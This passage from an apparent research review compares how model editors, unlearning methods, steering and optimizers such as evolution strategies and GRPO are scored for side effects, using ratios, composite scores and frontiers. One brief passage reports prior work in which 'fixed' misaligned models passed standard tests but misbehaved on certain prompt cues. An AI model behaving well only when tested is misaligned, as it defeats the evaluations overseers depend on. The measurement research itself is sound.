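The result is 1 if the two states point in the same direction, and the researchers multiply it by 100. The measure requires no reference answers, so they could generate 6,000 test inputs from 2,000 prompts without human labelling.

After 1,000 edits to a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights, three editors scored as follows:

| Editor | CounterFact specificity | Embedding stability |
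|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 77.2 | 83.3 |
| RECT | 70.7 | 83.8 |
| MEMIT | 70.1 | 83.7 |

AlphaEdit led by more than six points on written questions but had no lead on the altered inputs. The differences in stability are too small to show that AlphaEdit was worse, and on GPT-J it led on both measures.

The altered inputs are also hard to interpret. Many don't correspond to any text that a user could type, and a change in the internal state may not change the answer. When little noise is added, an altered version of the edited prompt may still express the edited fact, so part of the measured change may be the target change. The inputs also stay near the CounterFact prompts, so they are unlikely to reveal a side effect such as harmful advice after training on code.

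### One probe set can favour either optimizer

If two optimizers cause side effects in different places, the choice of probe set can decide which looks better. Suppose optimizers A and B produce the same target change, but A also changes 10% of a model's factual answers and 2% of its advice, while B changes 2% of the factual answers and 10% of the advice. On a probe set of 90 factual questions and 10 requests for advice, A changes 9.2% of answers and B changes 2.8%. With 10 factual questions and 90 requests for advice, the figures are reversed. In real comparisons, different held-out tests also rank ES and GRPO in opposite orders.

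There is some reason to expect optimizers to differ in where their side effects fall. In Ren's analysis of gradient descent, a training step has more effect on examples that the model processes similarly to the training example. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) found that the distance between a prompt and the training data, measured inside the model, strongly predicted how badly a misaligned model would answer, but its experiments covered only supervised fine-tuning. There is no obvious reason for the random part of an ES update to follow the same pattern. If its effects are more evenly spread, ES would look better than gradient descent on a probe set close to the training task and worse on a distant one.

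### Why random sampling is not enough

Drawing the questions at random, for example from a log of real users' prompts, would be much better than choosing them. Nobody could tilt the comparison by picking convenient questions, and the average change on the sample would be an unbiased estimate of the average change over the whole log.

However, rare changes barely affect an average, even when they are serious. Suppose optimizer A slightly rewords the model's answers, shifting its output on every prompt by 0.02 nats. Optimizer B leaves the output unchanged on 999 prompts in 1,000 but shifts it by 5 nats on the last, turning a safe answer into dangerous advice. B's average shift is 0.005 nats, so its side-effect ratio is a quarter of A's if the target changes are equal, but most developers would still prefer A.

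A small sample would probably miss B's failure. With 300 random prompts, the chance of drawing no affected prompts is 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 74%. It takes about 3,000 prompts to reduce that chance to 5%. Even then, finding no failures would only suggest a rate below about 1 in 1,000, and a service that answers a million prompts a day could still give up to 1,000 dangerous answers daily.

KL divergence can understate a serious change even on an affected prompt. Suppose we sort a model's possible answers into harmful and harmless, and training raises the probability of a harmful one from 0.01% to 4.7%. The divergence between these two distributions, with the base model as the first argument, is about 0.047 nats. A shift from (0.7, 0.3) to (0.55, 0.45) gives about the same divergence, but might be only a slight change in preference between two equally good phrasings.

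Random prompts also represent only the source they are drawn from. A log of past prompts may contain few attempts at misuse and none of the uses people will find later. Some failures appear only with a particular trigger. Domingues and colleagues describe earlier work in which attempts to fix emergent misalignment produced models that passed standard tests but still misbehaved when prompts contained certain cues.

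A larger random sample can solve part of this problem, but researchers also need to look where serious failures are likely. They could report both the average change on random prompts and the rate of serious failures on prompts chosen to provoke them. They could also search for unexpected differences, as Pope and colleagues did. The search should be equally thorough for every optimizer, because searching only one optimizer's models would mostly uncover that optimizer's faults. Every model should then answer new questions based on all the findings.

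## Combining target change and off-target change in one number

With a probe set, researchers can measure how much each method changed the target and how much it changed everything else. A method that does better on both is clearly preferable. More often, one method changes the target more but also has larger side effects, so researchers combine the two results into one score. They use several rules for this, which can rank the same methods differently. A good way to test a rule is to see how it scores a method that does nothing, since that method has no side effects but is useless.

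### Harmonic mean: CounterFact's overall score

Meng and colleagues summarise CounterFact's efficacy score E, paraphrase score P and neighbourhood score N by their harmonic mean:

S = 3 / (1/E + 1/P + 1/N)

For ROME on GPT-2 XL, this is 3 / (1/100 + 1/96.4 + 1/75.4) = 89.2. The result is low whenever one of the three scores is low, so perfect efficacy can't make up for damage to the neighbours. MEND-CF, which uses a second neural network to predict the weight changes, had an efficacy score of 100% and a paraphrase score of 97.0%, but only 5.5% of the neighbours passed, so its overall score was 14.9.

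The unedited model scored 30.5, about twice as much as MEND-CF. It passed 78.1% of the neighbourhood prompts, and it already preferred the false answer on 22.2% of the prompts to be edited. Ranking no edit above MEND-CF seems reasonable, but the unedited score varies from model to model, and readers need to know it to interpret the other scores. Fine-tuning GPT-J raised its score from 23.6 to 25.5, which looks like a slight improvement, although the share of neighbourhood prompts it passed fell from 83.0% to 10.3%.

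The practical maximum score also depends on the model. An editor that made every edit perfectly and left GPT-2 XL's neighbours unchanged would score 3 / (1/100 + 1/100 + 1/78.1) ≈ 91.5, so ROME's 89.2 is close to the maximum. Methods with similar scores can also have different faults. On GPT-2 XL, ordinary fine-tuning scored 65.1 and constrained fine-tuning scored 66.9, but ordinary fine-tuning mainly damaged neighbours, while constrained fine-tuning mainly failed on paraphrases.

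### Product: S-unlearning

Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, multiply a score for forgetting by a score for retained ability. For hazardous knowledge, they base these scores on WMDP and MMLU. Both tests have four options per question, so they first correct for guessing:

corrected accuracy = (accuracy − 0.25) / 0.75, limited to the range from 0 to 1

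S-unlearning = (1 − corrected WMDP accuracy) × corrected MMLU accuracy

Suppose a base model scores 55% on WMDP and 62.5% on MMLU. The corrected accuracies are 0.4 and 0.5, so S-unlearning is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 before any unlearning. If unlearning then lowers WMDP to 25% and MMLU to 47.5%, the score is 1 × 0.3 = 0.30 again. A model that has lost all the hazardous knowledge and 15 points on MMLU therefore scores the same as the base model.

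The combined score is a product, so it is zero if either factor is zero. This strongly penalises methods that destroy general ability. The four untouched models in the study scored between 0.27 and 0.30. The paper's new method scored 0.00 on Llama3.1-8B but had the best score on the other three models.

For toxicity, Atil and colleagues replace the first factor with 1 minus the toxicity of the model's output. Their method raised Llama3.1-8B's score from 0.34 to 0.43, the largest gain in that comparison. An unmodified Qwen2.5-7B also scored 0.43, so, as with the harmonic mean, the score is informative only when compared with the base model's.

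### Difference: forget quality minus retain degradation

Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026), in *Learning What to Forget*, avoid this problem by measuring both changes relative to the base model. Another language model judges the answers to reworded questions. If unlearning changes the judge's score from F to F′ on the forget set and from R to R′ on the retain set, then

forget quality = 1 − F′/F

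retain degradation = 1 − R′/R

unlearning quality = forget quality − retain degradation

Any negative result is replaced with zero. This forget quality is a percentage reduction, unrelated to the p-value that TOFU also calls forget quality.

A method that does nothing has an unlearning quality of exactly 0, and a method that lowers the retain score by about the same percentage as the forget score has one close to 0. For example, on TOFU's smallest forget set, a gradient-difference method lowered a small Llama model's forget score from 90.0 to 77.5 and its retain score from 41.5 to 35.9. The method's forget quality was 13.9% and its retain degradation was 13.6%, so its unlearning quality was only 0.3%.

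Replacing negative scores with zero hides some failures. On RWKU, a benchmark about real public figures, DPO had a forget quality of 12.3% and a retain degradation of 17.0%. The difference is −4.7, but the published score is 0, the same score an unchanged model would get.

Subtraction also gives a point of forgetting and a point of retention equal weight, and a developer may disagree with that weighting. When Yüce and colleagues tuned the learning rate of a method called SatImp on RWKU, they ranked the settings by a similar difference. They then rejected the top setting because the model had forgotten too little, and used the second-ranked setting instead.

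### How the plain ratio ranks the same methods

A lower side-effect ratio is better, unlike the other three scores. The table applies all four rules to results that Yüce and colleagues published for TOFU's largest forget set and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. T is forget quality and D is retain degradation, both in per cent. The other columns are new calculations from these rounded figures. The harmonic mean and the product use 1 − D as the measure of retention.

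| Method | T | D | Harmonic mean | Difference | Product | Ratio D/T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATWU | 95.2 | 3.5 | 95.8 | 91.7 | 91.9 | 0.037 |
| JensUn | 98.0 | 9.6 | 94.0 | 88.4 | 88.6 | 0.098 |
| RMU | 87.2 | 1.3 | 92.6 | 85.9 | 86.1 | 0.015 |
| DPO | 59.5 | 15.0 | 70.0 | 44.5 | 50.6 | 0.252 |
| NPO | 48.0 | 5.0 | 63.8 | 43.0 | 45.6 | 0.104 |
| No change | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined |

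The harmonic mean, the difference and the product all rank ATWU, the paper's own method, first and NPO last. The ratio ranks RMU first and DPO last. It measures only damage per unit of target change, not the total target change, so a method that forgot 1% and damaged 0.01% would have a ratio of 0.01 and rank above every method in the table.

Whether ATWU or RMU is better depends on how much the developer cares about damage. If a point of damage counts w times as much as a point of forgetting, the two methods tie when 95.2 − 3.5w = 87.2 − 1.3w, or w ≈ 3.6. RMU is better for a developer who weights damage more heavily than that.

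No rule can correct for side effects that the probe set missed. For example, JensUn ranks second under three of the rules, but its model had become so repetitive that a judge preferred its answers to the original model's in only about 11% of comparisons, where 50% would mean equal quality.

The ratio is undefined (0/0) for a method that does nothing. This matters in practice because some real methods don't change their target substantially.

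### Ten editors compared by ratio

In their audit of specificity scores, Liu and colleagues tested ten editors on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with 2,000 edits on each dataset. Before editing, the efficacy score was 7.6% on CounterFact and 38.1% on zsRE. The table gives each editor's gain over these scores, in percentage points, and the KL divergence on unrelated questions, in nats. The ratios, which are not in the paper, are its KL figures divided by these gains.

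| Editor | CounterFact: gain | KL | KL per point | zsRE: gain | KL | KL per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RECT | 89.2 | 0.42 | 0.0047 | 53.7 | 0.58 | 0.0108 |
| PRUNE | 89.9 | 0.43 | 0.0048 | 54.4 | 0.59 | 0.0108 |
| MEMIT | 89.8 | 0.43 | 0.0048 | 54.2 | 0.59 | 0.0109 |
| NAMET | 89.8 | 0.43 | 0.0048 | 54.4 | 0.61 | 0.0112 |
| EMMET | 92.2 | 0.54 | 0.0059 | 58.9 | 0.69 | 0.0117 |
| AlphaEdit | 88.0 | 0.63 | 0.0072 | 52.7 | 0.92 | 0.0175 |
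| WISE | 10.4 | 0.09 | 0.0087 | 2.5 | 1.75 | 0.7000 |
| AdaEdit | 91.4 | 1.09 | 0.0119 | 54.6 | 2.19 | 0.0401 |
| PMET | 91.6 | 1.15 | 0.0126 | 55.1 | 2.29 | 0.0416 |
| RLEdit | 50.2 | 5.62 | 0.1120 | 32.9 | 3.51 | 0.1067 |

On CounterFact, WISE changed the unrelated answers far less than any other editor. But it raised efficacy only from 7.6% to 18.0%, so its divergence per point of efficacy gained is nearly twice MEMIT's. This ratio shows that WISE had few side effects mainly because it changed the target answers so little.

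The nine editors other than WISE rank in the same order on both datasets, which suggests that the ratio reflects something stable about them. The top four are too close to separate, since rounding the KL figures to two decimals could change their order.

WISE falls from seventh place to last on zsRE, where its ratio is about 64 times MEMIT's. Its divergence is only three times MEMIT's, and the rest of the gap comes from its gain of just 2.5 points. A gain of 5 points would have halved the ratio, but the editor would still have been nearly useless. WISE is a poor editor in this test, as its high ratio indicates, but the factor of 64 doesn't measure how much damage it did.

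### When the ratio turns negative

Unlike KL divergence, a fall in accuracy can be negative, because accuracy sometimes rises. When Liu and colleagues measured exact-match accuracy on CounterFact's unrelated questions, MEMIT raised it from 21.3% to 23.4%. Its "damage" was therefore −2.1 points and its ratio −2.1/89.8 ≈ −0.023. AlphaEdit's ratio is lower, at −2.8/88.0 ≈ −0.032, so it would rank above MEMIT even though it moved the answers further from the base model's.

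On zsRE, the editors with the largest gains in exact-match accuracy were among those that changed the model most. AdaEdit raised accuracy from 0.2% to 10.0% and MEMIT raised it to 5.1%, giving ratios of −0.18 and −0.09. AdaEdit looks twice as good as MEMIT by this ratio, but was almost four times worse by KL divergence per point. The edits may only have taught the model to answer in the dataset's terse style (see the discussion of specificity).

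When the ratio is negative, a larger gain on the target can also make the score look worse. Suppose two editors both raise accuracy on unrelated questions by 2 points, but one gains 10 points on the target and the other gains 90. Their ratios are −0.2 and −0.022, so the editor with the smaller target gain gets the lower, supposedly better, ratio.

The denominator can be negative too. On zsRE, WISE lowered the score on paraphrases of the edited questions from 37.6% to 2.0%. If paraphrases defined the target, its ratio of off-target to target change would be 1.75/(−35.6) ≈ −0.05, and WISE would come first in a list sorted from lowest to highest despite doing worst on the target.

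Researchers can avoid negative numerators by using a distance such as KL divergence and reporting gains and losses in accuracy separately. When the target change is zero or negative, they should report that the method failed and give no ratio.

### Averages and margins of error

A study of several tasks has to average their ratios somehow. It can add up the off-target changes and divide by the sum of the target changes, as Hoy and colleagues did in their comparison of optimizers, or it can calculate a ratio for each task and take the mean. For MEMIT on the two datasets, the choice hardly matters:

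- Ratio of sums: (0.43 + 0.59) / (89.8 + 54.2) ≈ 0.0071
- Mean of ratios: (0.0048 + 0.0109) / 2 ≈ 0.0078

For WISE, the corresponding figures are 0.14 and 0.35. The mean of ratios gives every task equal weight, so one task where the method barely works can dominate it. The ratio of sums in effect weights each task by its target change, which makes it more stable, but it can hide a task where the method did harm and achieved nothing. So researchers should publish the numerator and denominator for every task, whichever average they use.

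A small denominator also makes the ratio very uncertain. A rough calculation can treat each of the 2,000 zsRE edits as a success or a failure, and the scores before and after editing as independent samples. The 95% confidence interval for WISE's gain of 2.5 points then runs from about −0.5 to 5.5. Dividing 1.75 nats by the values in that interval gives ratios either above 0.32, with no upper limit, or below −3.3. The same calculation for MEMIT gives a narrow interval, from 0.0104 to 0.0114. The before and after scores come from the same questions, so analyzing each question's change would probably narrow both intervals, but that would require the individual results.

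In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) excluded weak interventions before measuring side effects. Activation steering adds a vector to a model's activations while it runs, for example to make the model more concise. They measured how steering one behaviour affected 66 others, but only if steering significantly changed the intended behaviour in the expected direction. Between 47 and 52 of the 67 behaviours passed this test, depending on the model.

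The same entry test would remove meaningless ratios from a comparison of optimizers. But if one optimizer passes on ten tasks and another on only three of them, comparing their average ratios would ignore the second optimizer's seven failures, so the number of exclusions has to appear next to the ratio.

Ong and colleagues also steered with random vectors to see how large an effect noise alone could produce. The judged scores moved by about 0.007 on a four-point scale, while the median significant side effect was 0.20 to 0.25. This control matters most when the numerator, the off-target change, is small. If that change is no larger than a random intervention's, a low ratio may reflect the measurement more than the method.

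### Why the ratio depends on step size

Even with perfect measurements, some ratios change with the size of the intervention. Write the change in the weights as s·d, where d is its direction and s its size. At s = 0, the model is the base model and the KL divergence is zero. Because the divergence can't be negative, this is the lowest point of the curve. A smooth curve is flat at its lowest point, so it has no term proportional to s, and for small changes

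KL ≈ a·s²

where a depends on the direction and the probe set. For example, suppose the base model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30. Lowering the first to 0.69 produces a divergence of about 0.00024 nats, and lowering it to 0.68 produces 0.00093, about four times as much.

Accuracy is different, because the base model is usually not at a minimum or maximum of accuracy on the target. Averaged over many questions, a small step therefore changes accuracy roughly in proportion to its size:

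accuracy gain ≈ b·s

If c is the counterpart of a for the target questions, the two kinds of ratio are

off-target KL / accuracy gain ≈ a·s² / (b·s) = (a/b)·s

off-target KL / target KL ≈ a·s² / (c·s²) = a/c

Suppose a small step causes a KL divergence of 0.001 nats on the probe set and 0.004 nats on the target, and raises accuracy by 2 points. Doubling the step increases the divergences to about 0.004 and 0.016 nats, and the accuracy gain to about 4 points. The ratio of probe-set KL to accuracy gain doubles from 0.0005 to 0.001 nats per point, while the ratio of probe-set KL to target KL stays at 0.25.

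Studies of steering have found the same pattern, although they vary the strength of a vector added to activations instead of the size of a weight change. *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (Wolf, Wies and colleagues, 2024) derives bounds under which desired behaviour improves linearly with the vector's length, while the probability of answering unrelated questions correctly falls with the square of that length. The paper's experiments broadly match these bounds. Light steering therefore improves behaviour with little loss of accuracy on unrelated questions, but each further unit of improvement reduces accuracy more than the last.

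Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, proved a similar result for a simplified language model that has learned its training data perfectly. They measured cross-entropy, the average of −ln p over the tokens that actually come next. For small steering strengths α, it rises by

½ · V · α²

where V is the average variance, over contexts, of how strongly the steering favours different tokens. In a perfectly trained model, this rise equals the KL divergence from the base model, so it is an instance of the rule above.

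In tests on eleven real language models, Taimeskhanov and colleagues also found a U-shaped curve around zero. The curve levelled off at large strengths because the output no longer depended on the prompt. The probability of the intended concept mostly followed an S-shaped curve. So neither the square law nor the straight line holds for large changes.

A researcher could therefore lower an optimizer's KL-per-accuracy ratio just by stopping sooner or using a smaller learning rate. If one optimizer takes small steps and another takes large ones, the first may look more precise even if both move the model in equally good directions. When changes are small, taking the square root of the divergence removes this advantage, because √KL and accuracy both grow in proportion to s. On CounterFact, WISE's plain ratio is 1.8 times MEMIT's, but with the square root it is about 4 times. The plain ratio may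 have made WISE look better than it should because WISE changed so little. The correction is only rough, however, because MEMIT's gain of 90 points is not a small change.

A KL-over-KL ratio is steadier, but it still rewards wrong or excessive movement on the target, as in the comparison of KLOD with LocFT-BF.

### Ceilings on the target change

Accuracy can't exceed 100%, but off-target change can keep growing after a method reaches that limit. ROME, fine-tuning and MEND-CF all had an efficacy score of 100% on GPT-2 XL, but their neighbourhood scores were very different. Dividing off-target change by efficacy gives all three the same denominator, so the ratio can't show whether all the change a method made was necessary or some of it came after the edit had succeeded.

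The same thing happens near a floor. Yüce and colleagues tested several learning rates on RWKU and measured how much of the reference answers' wording the models still produced. For the gradient-difference method, raising the learning rate by a factor of 2.3 lowered this score from 0.053 to 0.033 on the forgotten people and from 0.445 to 0.346 on related knowledge that the model should have kept. In that range, the score fell about five times as much on the related knowledge as on the forgotten people.

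The ratio also depends on the base model's starting score. An editor can gain at most 92.4 points on CounterFact but only 61.9 on zsRE, where the base model already scores 38.1%. MEMIT's ratio is 2.3 times as high on zsRE as on CounterFact. Dividing by the share of the possible gain instead (97% on CounterFact and 88% on zsRE) reduces this to 1.5 times, so much of the difference between the datasets comes from the base model's higher starting score on zsRE. This correction does not change the ranking of optimizers that start from the same base model and train on the same task.

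### Frontier comparisons

In a frontier comparison, researchers run each method at several strengths and plot target change on the horizontal axis and off-target change on the vertical axis. A method's frontier is the least off-target change it achieves at each level of target change. If one method's frontier lies below another's everywhere, that method is better by any sensible rule. If the frontiers cross, the choice depends on how much target change the developer needs.

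On a plot of side effects against target change, every method's frontier includes the origin, because doing nothing produces neither. A side-effect ratio is the slope of a straight line from the origin to one of the method's results. If side effects grow with the square of the dose, the frontier curves upwards and the ratio depends on which result the researcher picked.

EMMET ranks only fifth of the ten editors by ratio, but it had the highest efficacy on both datasets, so no other editor in the table matches its target change with less divergence. AlphaEdit, AdaEdit, PMET and RLEdit each have less target change and more divergence than some other editor. These results give only a partial frontier, since Liu and colleagues report one setting per editor. MEMIT with a weaker penalty on side effects might have matched EMMET.

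A cheaper approach is to compare methods at one matched level. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, do this by mixing the weights from before and after unlearning:

mixed weights = (1 − α) · base weights + α · unlearned weights

They choose the largest α that keeps a required share of the base model's performance on the retained data, and compare how much each mixed model has forgotten. They measure memory by extraction strength, which is 1 if a model can reproduce an answer from the question alone and falls as the model needs to be given more of the answer first.

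Before this adjustment, gradient ascent had removed nearly everything, including what it should have kept, while NPO had kept more but forgotten less. The table gives the results after the adjustment for Llama-2-7B on a forget set of 5% of TOFU:

| Model | Extraction strength, retained data | Extraction strength, forgotten data |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.78 | 0.70 |
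| NPO | 0.72 | 0.11 |

Once gradient ascent had to preserve the retained data, it forgot almost nothing. The two methods were only roughly matched on retained data, with gradient ascent keeping 94% of the base model's score and NPO keeping 87%, but that difference is unlikely to explain such a large gap in forgetting. The result also didn't hold with a forget set of 1%, where gradient ascent left less of the forgotten data than NPO did (0.13 compared with 0.25).

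A single matched level could also happen to favor one method, so *GRU* (2025) repeats the comparison with models that keep 85%, 90% and 95% of their original performance. This gives three points on each frontier.

Mixing weights is convenient because it needs no further training, and Wang and colleagues found that it changed performance smoothly, whereas results were very sensitive to training settings. But stopping the optimizer early would produce a different model. If the square law holds, halving the weight change halves the gain in accuracy and removes three quarters of the divergence, so mixing helps a method that overshot its target. A comparison of optimizers as people use them should instead plot copies of the model saved during training.

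### When a frontier is worth the cost

If two methods produce the same target change, the harmonic mean, difference, product and ratio all favour the one with less off-target change. The simplest fair way to compare two optimizers is therefore to train both to the same accuracy and then measure their side effects, for which a single ratio is enough.

A frontier is preferable when the target changes differ widely, when one of them is small or near its ceiling, or when different developers would want different amounts of change. Researchers have measured frontiers for supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Frontiers can be compared only at levels of target change that both methods reach. If one optimizer never exceeds 70% accuracy, its side effects can't be compared at 80%, and its failure to reach 80% is a separate result.

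The main drawback is the amount of work. Ong and colleagues needed about 128,000 generated answers per model to measure side effects at five steering strengths. Yüce and colleagues paid roughly $180 in judge-model fees for one final evaluation pass. At that price, testing two optimizers at five strengths with three random seeds would take 30 evaluations and cost about $5,400, excluding training. Saving several copies of the model from each training run reduces the amount of training but not the number of evaluations.

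Each method also needs tuning, because a badly tuned method's curve shows more damage than the method has to cause. Yüce and colleagues ran 50 trials per method on a small model for TOFU, and chose among them with a score that took less compute because they couldn't run the full evaluation each time. With this tuning, RMU outperformed several newer methods, contrary to earlier reports. An optimizer comparison could go wrong in the same way if researchers spent weeks tuning their preferred optimizer and used default settings for the other.

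## Evolution strategies and gradient-based reinforcement learning compared

Hoy and colleagues compared the side effects of ES and GRPO after training that produced similar gains in accuracy. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open model with about 4 billion weights, on four tasks with 200 prompts each. The first task was Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3. Mathematics, chemistry and reading comprehension followed. ES ran for 100 rounds per task with 30 altered copies of the model per round, while GRPO made about 80 updates per task.

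ES's gains on the task being trained at each of the four stages totaled 69 percentage points, and GRPO's totaled 65. The two methods therefore improved the target tasks by similar amounts, although ES used about 3.7 times as much computation.

### The published ratio

Hoy and colleagues trained with each method on three random seeds and calculated the ratio of off-task to on-task KL divergence for each run. The mean ratio was 0.533 (standard deviation 0.407) for ES and 0.228 (standard deviation 0.108) for GRPO. ES changed answers on the other tasks 2.3 times as much as GRPO did, relative to the change on the trained task. But the two means are about 1.3 standard errors apart, so chance could easily have produced the difference.

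Hoy and colleagues also give the median, lowest and highest divergence for every pair of trained and tested tasks. The table is a new calculation from their medians. Divergences are in nats, and "off-task" is the mean over the three tasks not being trained.

| Stage | ES: on-task | Off-task | Ratio | GRPO: on-task | Off-task | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 0.200 | 0.111 | 0.56 | 0.381 | 0.038 | 0.10 |
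| Mathematics | 0.080 | 0.215 | 2.7 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 1.0 |
| Chemistry | 1.100 | 0.071 | 0.06 | 0.117 | 0.020 | 0.17 |
| Reading | 0.102 | 0.077 | 0.76 | 0.239 | 0.026 | 0.11 |
| Sum of stages | 1.482 | 0.474 | 0.32 | 0.746 | 0.093 | 0.125 |

The overall ratios, 0.32 for ES and 0.125 for GRPO, are both lower than the published means, but ES's is still about 2.6 times GRPO's. The ratios vary much more between individual stages. In the mathematics stage, GRPO's ratio is 1.0 even though it hardly changed any answers. Its on-task divergence, the denominator, was only 0.009 nats, which makes the ratio unstable. In the chemistry stage, GRPO has the higher ratio because ES changed the chemistry answers so much, which made its denominator large.

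The chemistry stage accounts for about three quarters of the on-task divergence for ES. Without it, the overall ratio rises from 0.32 to 1.06 for ES but stays at about 0.12 for GRPO, a ninefold difference between the optimizers.

Dividing off-task divergence by accuracy gain instead of on-task divergence also widens the gap between ES and GRPO. From the medians, off-task divergence was about 0.0069 nats per point of accuracy gained for ES and 0.0014 for GRPO, a 4.8-fold difference. The gap widens because ES had about twice the on-task divergence of GRPO for a similar gain in accuracy, which had lowered its ratio of off-task to on-task KL divergence. The accuracy figures are slightly uncertain, since the same unedited model scored 61.4% on mathematics in the ES runs and 66.2% in the GRPO runs.

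### How one run can dominate the average

Each pair of tasks has three runs, so the lowest, median and highest values are the complete data. After chemistry training with GRPO, the divergence on reading comprehension was 0.028, 0.038 and 4.431 nats. The third value accounts for 83% of all the off-task divergence in the GRPO experiment, and its size affects an average but not the median.

| How the three runs are combined | ES | GRPO |
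|---|---|---|
| Mean of the three ratios (published) | 0.533 | 0.228 |
| Ratio calculated from medians | 0.32 | 0.125 |
| Total off-task divergence / total on-task divergence | 0.35 | 0.31 |

The optimizers look nearly the same when all the runs are pooled. The median off-task divergence per point of accuracy is 4.8 times as high for ES, but the pooled values are almost equal.

The extreme value probably reflects real damage. Mean accuracy on reading comprehension fell from 85.6% to 82.1% during GRPO's chemistry stage, and the standard deviation across runs rose from 1.7 to 8.0 points, so at least one run must have become much worse at the task. The next stage trained the model on reading comprehension, which restored its accuracy. The medians describe what usually happens, but a developer who will train only one model also needs to know about the bad run.

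ES has a similar problem with the ratio's denominator, on-task divergence, which in the chemistry stage was 0.106 nats in one run, 1.100 in another and 3.062 in the third. The published ranges imply that the overall ratio for ES was above 0.7 in the first run and below 0.31 in the last. Most of this variation comes from how much the chemistry answers changed, which is little evidence of side effects.

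Comparing the off-task divergences directly gives a more consistent result. The median divergence was higher for ES in all twelve pairs of a trained task and a different tested task. In nine of those pairs, every ES run diverged more than every GRPO run. Since the two methods gained similar accuracy, this is better evidence than the ratio that ES usually caused more off-target change in this experiment.

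Hoy and colleagues repeated the experiment once on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and the result after the first stage, Countdown, was different. Both methods had gained about 35 points, but GRPO had larger side effects by either measure. Its mean off-task divergence was 0.139 nats, with a ratio of 1.9, compared with 0.110 nats and a ratio of 1.6 for ES. One run per method is too few to establish a general difference between models.

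### Improvements and losses on other tasks

Some of the off-task change was beneficial. The largest median for ES was 0.313 nats, on chemistry during mathematics training. Chemistry accuracy rose from 64.4% to 69.5% in that stage, compared with a rise of only one point under GRPO. A developer might well see this part of ES's larger side effects as an advantage.

Other changes did harm. By the end of the four stages, Countdown accuracy had fallen from 74.5% to 64.9% in the ES runs, with a large spread between runs, while it had risen slightly in the GRPO runs, from 69.2% to 70.5%. On Llama, accuracy rose from 37.8% to 40.3% with GRPO but fell by about half with ES, from 37.4% to 20.3%, even though the ES model's divergence had looked slightly better than GRPO's after the first stage.

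Hoy and colleagues also gave the Qwen models two tests unrelated to the training: MMLU, the test of academic knowledge, and IFEval, which checks whether answers obey explicit instructions such as length limits. The scores are percentages:

| Test | Base model | After ES | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 77.5 | 73.8 (−3.7) | 78.3 (+0.8) |
| IFEval | 79.7 | 81.9 (+2.2) | 78.4 (−1.3) |

ES looks worse on MMLU and better on IFEval. The MMLU result is stronger evidence because the test has 14,042 questions, so a fall of 3.7 points means about 520 fewer correct answers. IFEval has only 541 prompts, and changes of about 12 and 7 prompts could be chance. The MMLU decline was also consistent, with scores falling in each of the four ES stages, although both methods scored 77.0% after the first stage.

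### Signal and drift

Hoy and colleagues explain why ES changes more than it needs to by splitting each update into a signal, which improves the reward, and random movement, which accumulates as drift.

To isolate the drift, suppose that the reward doesn't depend on the weights at all. The rewards of the N copies then carry no information about the noise, so each weight moves by a random amount with a standard deviation of α/√N, where α is the step size. The squared lengths of independent random steps add up, so after T rounds in a model with d weights, the expected squared distance from the start is

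squared drift = α²Td/N

Hoy and colleagues used α = 0.00075 and N = 30, and the model has about 4.02 billion weights. After 100 rounds, the formula gives a squared drift of about 7,540, or a distance of 86.8. The measured distance was 87.3. After all four stages, the predicted distance was 173.7 and the measured distance was 173.0. The predictions are this close even though the formula has no constants to adjust. The model trained with GRPO had moved only 1.8 after four stages.

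The formula would be exact if no weight mattered to the reward, yet the model learned. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, help to explain how. They derived the size of the two parts of an update for a reward that rises steadily in one direction, the gradient. If all the differences in reward between the copies come from that slope, then on average

movement along the gradient = α

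movement in all other directions = α√((d − 1)/N)

With Hoy and colleagues' settings, the sideways movement in one round is about 11,600 times as large as the useful movement. The useful steps all point the same way, so their total grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T, while the random sideways steps partly cancel and their total grows only with √T. After 100 rounds, the sideways movement is about 1,160 times as large as the useful movement.

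Learning can still work despite this random drift if most sideways directions have little effect on the reward. In directions that do affect it, copies that have moved the wrong way score worse, and the next update pulls the model back, which limits the drift. Nothing corrects drift in directions that don't affect the Countdown reward, even though it may damage the model's answers to questions about other subjects, such as history.

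Dailey and colleagues observed an extreme case of this averaging when they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on small Sudoku puzzles. All 30 copies in a round often scored worse than the model they came from, yet the model kept improving. The copies' relative scores still showed which directions were less bad. The model learned less when the researchers moved it only towards the best copy, by the length of a normal update, than when they averaged all 30.

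They also found that random changes of the size used in training barely altered the base model's average reward, but clearly lowered the reward of the model after 100 rounds of training. A newly learned skill may thus be easier to damage than the abilities the model had before training. This would fit the loss of Countdown accuracy in Hoy and colleagues' later stages, when the Countdown reward no longer corrected the drift.

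Gradient-based training also causes some drift, because each update uses a random batch of examples. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026), models fine-tuned with gradients slowly lost internal representations of a rule that training had suppressed. The speed of this loss depended on the number of steps times the square of the learning rate, just as squared drift in ES depends on α²T. Gradient methods therefore differ from ES in the amount of drift, and some of that difference depends on settings. Hoy and colleagues steadily lowered GRPO's learning rate during each run but kept the ES step size constant, which may be one reason GRPO's weights had almost stopped moving after 50 steps.

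### Moving the weights in random directions

The drift formula predicts how far the weights move, but not how much the answers change. To investigate that, Hoy and colleagues moved a model's weights by increasing distances along the directions that ES and GRPO had taken and along several random directions.

Accuracy on the trained tasks rose quickly along the GRPO direction, then fell beyond the point GRPO had reached. It rose gradually along the ES direction, over a much longer distance. Moving along the ES direction lowered MMLU and IFEval scores about as much as moving the same distance in random directions. The GRPO direction lowered them more per unit of distance, but the GRPO update was only about a hundredth as long as the ES update.

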